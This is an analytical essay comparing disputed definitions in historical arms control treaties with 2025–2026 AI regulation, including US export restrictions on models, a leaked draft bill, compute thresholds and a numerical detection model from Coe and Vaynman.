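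In *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Miller (2026) reported that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns. Conner adds that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. By then, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), some people in the industry were longing for regulation like President Biden's, which had at least set a numerical threshold.

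### Proof before a judge

Anthropic had been circulating a confidential draft bill in Congress that proposed a very different arrangement. Politico published the draft on 16 October. Under it, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web reported, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, partly because evaluators would not need a licence.

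A court has no commercial interest in the model, hears both sides and has to give reasons. But the draft would move the dispute from the meaning of "dangerous" to the meaning of "imminent", a word that fits a capability threshold badly. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon is dangerous because someone may one day use it that way, and before release the government might have no evidence that anyone was planning to. A judge who read "imminent" strictly could therefore rule against the government even if it proved everything that Anthropic's own threshold requires. The standard would be much easier to meet if the judge took the word to mean that millions of people would soon have access to the ability.

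Judges might become involved anyway, on constitutional grounds. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it unclear whether a model's parameters count as speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include the protections that speech receives. American courts have often struck down permit schemes for marches and leaflets because officials could refuse a permit without a definite standard.

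### Discretion or licensing

Officials have a good argument for discretion. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. If the developer cannot specify the test, legislators are unlikely to do better, and a test fixed in law in 2025 might already be useless. Publishing the exact test would also let companies train their models to pass it. A government that learns of a dangerous ability days before a release needs to act faster than it could write a regulation.

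The argument against is that discretion without a stated criterion works like a licence, even if the law calls it voluntary. After June 2026, a developer planning a major release knew that the government could take a model off the market but not what would lead it to do so, so the prudent course was to ask first. Conner's title calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. This is arguably worse for companies than an open licensing system, which has published conditions, a decision deadline and a way to appeal. An official who can withhold permission without giving a reason can also use that power to reward friends or punish critics, whether or not anyone did so in this case.

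The restrictions lasted only 18 days, and one directive is weak evidence of a permanent system. Still, the administration took more discretion than the argument for it supports. Officials need room to judge whether a particular model is dangerous, but that does not explain why they should keep secret which kinds of model they examine, how long they may take or who can overrule them. Google and OpenAI publish the capabilities they are worried about and the steps that follow, while leaving room for judgement about each model. A government could do the same without revealing any test questions.

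## Do disputed definitions cause rules to fail?

In several of these cases, the parties argued for years over a definition, and the rule then collapsed, stalled or came out weaker than its supporters wanted. The dispute over the definition may not have caused these outcomes, though Cook argues in *Taming Killer Robots* that much of the disagreement over using autonomous weapons comes from an often unstated disagreement about what "autonomous" means.

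Stated generally, the argument has three steps:

1. If a rule's scope is unclear, each party reads the rule in its own favour.
2. Rivals then cannot tell whether a party has broken the rule or merely reads it differently.
3. They stop trusting each other, and the rule collapses or they never adopt it.

Research on weapons bans gives some support to the idea that disputed definitions cause rules to fail. Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, compared past attempts at bans and found that clear wording helps governments know what they are giving up when they ratify, makes them less likely to fund research on related weapons, and usually lets other states recognise a violation. Vague bans have done worse. Crootof's example is a 1907 declaration against dropping explosives from balloons or "by other new methods of a similar nature", which more states might have ratified without the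 quoted phrase. But Crootof also notes that governments became much less willing to ban bombing from the air once they had aeroplanes, so they may have understood the phrase and disliked what it covered.

### The cases side by side

The table rates each rule on clarity and on the other features that might explain its outcome. "Value" means military value for the weapons and commercial value for the AI models.

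| Rule | Scope criterion | Clarity | Value of what it restricts | Ease of checking | Who decides doubtful cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding bullets, 1899 | Construction and behaviour in the body | High for bare-nosed bullets, low for later designs | Low for most armies | Easy from a cartridge, hard from a wound | Each state | Largely held, but lawful bullets could wound as badly |
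| Large warships, 1922–36 | Tons and gun calibre | High | High | Easy, except for small excesses | Each state | Held for 14 years, with some cheating |
| Submarine attacks, 1936 | Conduct towards "merchant vessels" | Low for armed ships, high on rescue | Very high in a long war | Fairly easy after a sinking | Each navy, and later a tribunal | Collapsed within months of war |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Purpose | High for sarin, low for "law enforcement" | Moderate | Good for specialised agents, poor for chlorine | Inspectors and a vote of the members | Mostly held, with breaches in Syria |
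| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Purpose of the design | Fairly high | Low | Poor | Each state | No open use in war |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Features of the design | High | High for some armies | Easy with the weapon in hand | Each state | Held among the parties, while the main users stayed out |
| Autonomous weapons, since 2013 | Capability | Low, then moderate from 2026 | High | Poor | Each state | No binding rule |
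| EU rules on systemic risk | Capability, presumed from compute | High, with gaps such as distillation | High | Good with access to records | The Commission, then the EU's court | In force, with an ageing threshold |
| California and New York | Compute, then revenue | High, with similar gaps | High, but the duties are light | Good with access to records | State officials, then courts | Enacted, with an ageing threshold |
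| Company safety policies | Capability | Low | High | Hard | Mostly the company | In use and often revised |

Across the ten cases, a rule's clarity was a poor predictor of whether it held. The bans on expanding bullets and chemical weapons mostly held, although informed readers disagreed about whether the first covered tumbling bullets and what counted as law enforcement under the second. The submarine rules failed even where they were clear, such as on whether crews could be left in lifeboats in mid-ocean. The ratings are rough, however, and the cases are not a fair sample because they were picked for their disputed definitions.

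A precise rule can also be easy to evade. Another declaration of 1899 outlawed asphyxiating gas only when projectiles released it, which clearly left out canisters. In 1915 Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) describes this as exploiting a loophole.

Whether a restriction fails is more closely related to the weapon's value than to disputes over its definition. Crootof found that most failed bans covered weapons that were very effective and, at the time, the only way to achieve some goal. Scharre and Lamberth consider military value the most important influence on whether states want a ban. They note that nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical ones, yet governments have given up only the chemical ones.

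This reasoning risks being circular, because a weapon that armies have given up may come to look useless. Chemical weapons are a partial answer, because most states do without them even though they have some military value, forcing an enemy to fight in masks that restrict breathing and vision. The warship limits are another exception, because the naval powers limited battleships for 14 years when they were the most valued weapons of their day.

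### Why checking matters

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute such exceptions to how easily rivals can check on each other. An agreement needs enough monitoring to reveal cheating, but the same monitoring may also reveal how to win a war against the inspected state. If the monitoring one side needs would endanger the other, they cannot make a deal.

Part of their model shows how much detection a deal needs. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, a state has no reason to arm secretly if

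(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that the rival detects one that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the most the deal can offer the state for complying, *G* is how much better off the state would be with the weapon than if it were punished, and *k* is the programme's cost. The left side is the state's expected loss from cheating, and the right side is its expected gain.

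Suppose *λ* is 0.2, *S* is 10, *G* is 40 and *k* is 1. The expected gain is 7, so the deal needs a detection rate of at least 62.5%. If inspections that thorough would also show the rival where to attack, no deal is possible, however well it is drafted.

Coe and Vaynman do not model disputed wording, but it would affect their result through *τ*. Suppose the rival detects 70% of secret programmes, which is enough to sustain the deal, but the accused state can pass off one in five of these as lawful under its own reading of the treaty. The effective rate falls to 56% and the deal fails. With 90% detection, the effective rate would fall only to 72% and the deal would survive. With 50% detection, the deal would have failed anyway. In this example, disputed wording changes the result only when detection is between about 63% and 78%. This suggests that an unclear definition can destroy a barely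 viable agreement but makes little difference to one that is secure or hopeless.

Compliance with the naval treaties was easy to check because battleships took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty thought inspections unnecessary because there could be "no real doubt as to the facts". The same governments discussed limits on air forces but never agreed on any. An aircraft factory could switch quickly from civil to military production, so checking would have required intrusive inspections. Britain opposed these partly because they would have shown how small its stocks of war material were. Defining military aviation was almost the same problem as checking compliance, since the British saw only a "narrow line" between commercial and military aviation.

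In other cases, checking failed even though nobody disputed a definition. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq and the United States agreed on what a nuclear weapon was. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed inspections of presidential palaces and security offices because the inspections could have helped Saddam Hussein's enemies overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. They could not tell compliance from a breach, as the second step of the argument predicts, but the cause was Iraq's obstruction rather than unclear wording.

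The talks between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles come closer to an experiment. The 1980–83 round failed, but the 1985–87 round produced a treaty after negotiators devised narrower inspections, including a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the secrets of other missiles. They were still arguing about inspections in the last stages, after they had settled the treaty's scope. The Soviet leadership had also changed between the two rounds, so better inspections may not be the only reason the second round succeeded.

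### Testing the three steps

The first step, that parties read an unclear rule in their own favour, is well supported. In 1914 Winston Churchill, then head of the Admiralty, told Parliament that Britain's armed merchant ships were not allowed to fight warships. Scharre and Lamberth quote instructions that allowed the ships to treat any approaching submarine as hostile, yet Britain still called their guns defensive. More recently, most of the rival definitions of autonomous weapons excluded weapons their proponents already had.

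The second step is weaker. According to Fenrick, the states at war in 1939–45 used much the same working definition of a merchant ship when they attacked each other's trade. If so, the rule collapsed even though they had come to agree in practice on its central term.

The third step assumes that trust depends on clear wording. *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow, 2007) explains compliance mainly by reciprocity, where each side obeys because it expects the other to answer a violation in kind. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) reports that Morrow's later study of 48 wars between states reached a similar conclusion. Reciprocity can break down without any dispute over words. In August 1940 German bombers hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler then ordered the Blitz.

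Morrow's 2007 study also tested the effect of clarity directly. When both sides had ratified the relevant treaty, legal clarity had "no statistically discernible effect" on the treatment of prisoners of war (quoted in Koremenos 2012, *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy*). Clarity did matter when there was no legal obligation. This is the most direct evidence against the claim that disputed definitions cause rules to fail, but states may refuse to ratify texts they find too unclear, and a study of ratified treaties would miss those failures.

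Scharre and Lamberth call clarity an "essential ingredient" of arms control, but they mostly mean simplicity rather than precision, so they contradict Morrow less than they seem to. They argue that soldiers can follow "no gas" more easily than a rule that allows a weapon against some targets and not others. The missile treaties between Washington and Moscow were precise but complicated, and Scharre and Lamberth think the treaties worked because only two countries had to agree and the rules applied in peacetime. The cluster munitions treaty looks simple because its drafters put the complications into the definition.

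They also suggest that the submarine rules might have survived if states had banned the weapon entirely or allowed it to attack only warships. The naval powers had tried and failed to agree on either rule at the Washington Naval Conference. Either would have been simpler, but would have taken more away from the navies that needed submarines.

### Definitions as a symptom

On the rival view, governments fight over definitions because they disagree about the rule. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that, within a government, an official who proposes openly breaking a treaty must do a lot of persuading, so opponents of the treaty usually dispute its interpretation and the exact content of the obligation instead. It also warns that states often depart from treaties without deciding to cheat, so an odd reading is not proof of bad faith.

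If bad wording was the obstacle, objectors should drop their opposition once the wording improves, whereas if it was a symptom, they should object to something else. In 1899 Germany's delegate opposed the limit on new muskets whether the text was precise or loose. In 2026 the CCW's parties finally had an agreed description of autonomous weapons, but Russia still refused to negotiate binding rules. New York's governor objected that the state's AI act was not specific enough, then signed a broader definition of a frontier model, with the heavier duties limited to large companies.

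Governments also change their view of a definition when their interests change, as the United States did over submarines. In an essay for the Naval Submarine League, Douglas concluded that nations disarm only so far as their relative strength stays about the same. China's 2018 announcement paired support for a ban with a very narrow definition. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* treats this as an example of a state using definitions to gain influence.

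The ban on blinding lasers seems to support the claim that disputed definitions cause rules to fail, because the United States dropped its objection once the text covered only weapons designed to blind. But the new wording was narrower as well as clearer, since it let armies keep their laser rangefinders. Changing a definition often changes what states are agreeing to, which makes it hard to tell whether the clearer wording or the new terms won their support.

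On balance, the symptom claim explains more, especially about why states refuse to adopt rules. The causal claim is stronger once a rule is in force. The gap in the definition of "merchant vessel" gave Germany's navy a legal argument for each step towards unrestricted warfare, and the term "law enforcement" gave Russia a legal argument for using gas in the Moscow theatre. In both cases, the unclear term made the act easier to defend, though it was probably not the reason for it.

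Better wording would not solve every problem with a ban on autonomous weapons. Crootof doubted that outsiders could detect violations however precisely a ban defined the weapons, citing conflicting reports about whether the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun, was autonomous. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer (2020) advised campaigners to demand a duty of human control instead of a ban on the weapons, and to press for majority voting in the CCW, which would remove each state's veto. By 2026 delegates had made progress on the wording but had kept the veto.

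### Deliberate vagueness and its cost

If the real disagreement is about substance, negotiators may do better to leave a term vague, which diplomats call constructive ambiguity. Troitskiy argues in *When is "Enough" Enough?* that this can help close a negotiation, citing examples that include the Iran nuclear deal and the Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine. The term "merchant vessel" helped close negotiations in 1930 and 1936 by leaving open whether armed ships kept their protection, and "instrument" did the same for the CCW's 2026 mandate.

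Vague wording can also help countries with different abilities carry out the same treaty. Kassab and Zaki use this in *Agree to Disagree?* to explain why many environmental agreements are loosely worded.

Vague promises tend to be weak. In *Commitment Ambiguity and Ambition in Climate Pledges*, Tørstad and Wiborg examined all the pledges under the Paris Agreement and found the ambiguous ones less ambitious than the precise ones. They attribute this partly to governments promising less when they are unsure what they can deliver, so clearer drafting alone might not have produced stronger pledges.

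Leaving a definition unsettled also means that someone has to settle it later. Koremenos reports that less precise agreements are more likely to give an international body the power to resolve disputes, which suggests that governments foresee this problem and sometimes plan for it. The members of the chemical weapons treaty settled part of the meaning of "law enforcement" by a vote in 2021. The submarine protocol had no such procedure, so naval commanders decided during a war what "merchant vessel" meant, and a court considered the question only after the ships had been sunk.

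Negotiators can sometimes avoid vagueness by agreeing on a precise measure without agreeing on the reasons for it. Legal theorists call this an incompletely theorised agreement, and *Bridging the Gap* (2021) argues for one on AI policy. For example, a legislator worried about biological weapons and another worried about fraud could both vote to require incident reports.

### How AI laws differ from weapons treaties

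Most of this evidence comes from states that had no authority above them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) points out that nobody outside an arms control agreement can force its members to comply, so they rely on reciprocity, whereas domestic regulation has an outside enforcer. The last step of the causal argument therefore fails for domestic rules. A developer that suspects a competitor of hiding a training run can complain to the regulator, but must still meet its own obligations. A dispute over whether distillation counts towards the EU threshold may be expensive, but a court can settle it while the law stays in force.

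Unlike states negotiating a treaty, companies cannot veto a statute they dislike, though they can lobby against it or keep a product out of the market. Their voluntary commitments are more like treaties. Google and Anthropic both make some of their duties depend on what competitors do, and each company interprets its own thresholds, so one company's lenient interpretation can give the others a reason to relax their own commitments.

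Compute is easier to check than most of what weapons treaties restrict. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) found no known major failures in the strongest widely used verification system for each of three types of nuclear treaty, although weaker predecessors had failed badly. On this basis, it expresses "qualified optimism" about checking AI development that needs very large amounts of computing. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party could verify an agreement without passing on secrets. Domestic regulators have an advantage here because a regulator with no model of its own to sell can play this part between competing companies, though the companies still have to trust it not to leak their methods.

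However, a number that is easy to check may measure the wrong thing, as submarine tonnage did and training compute can. Rapid technical change makes this worse. Scharre and Lamberth advise governments regulating a new technology in advance to focus on a weapon's intended use, because technical details will change. This worked for lasers but works poorly for general-purpose AI, because models that could help make a weapon are usually intended for office work and programming. Regulators are left with defining AI models by compute, which goes out of date, or by capability, which is hard to test. AI laws therefore depend more than the older treaties did on someone having the power to revise them, which the European Commission has and California's officials lack.

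### Where the older lessons still apply

The differences shrink when the rule is between governments. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies Coe and Vaynman's work to AI and concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. Agreements work best when the restricted technology is easy to tell apart from permitted ones and has few other uses, and AI meets neither condition. Better monitoring tools may not solve this, because they can also make espionage more effective, as *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues. A commentary in War on the Rocks adds that some nuclear treaties rested on rough equality between the two sides, while a race for AI might leave the winner with a lasting monopoly.

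Clear wording would not remove these obstacles. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, had detailed counting rules and provided for inspections, but it still expired in early 2026. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites the expiry as a sign of how politically difficult any agreement on military AI would be.

Within a country, the value of what a law restricts still matters, but it mainly influences legislators. California and New York attached fairly light duties to their thresholds. If a future law could keep a model worth billions of dollars off the market, the developer would have much more reason to contest every operation counted towards the total. The fact that there is little dispute over these definitions now is therefore weak evidence that they would survive under a stricter law. A court could still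 settle such a dispute, but probably only after the developer had trained its next model.
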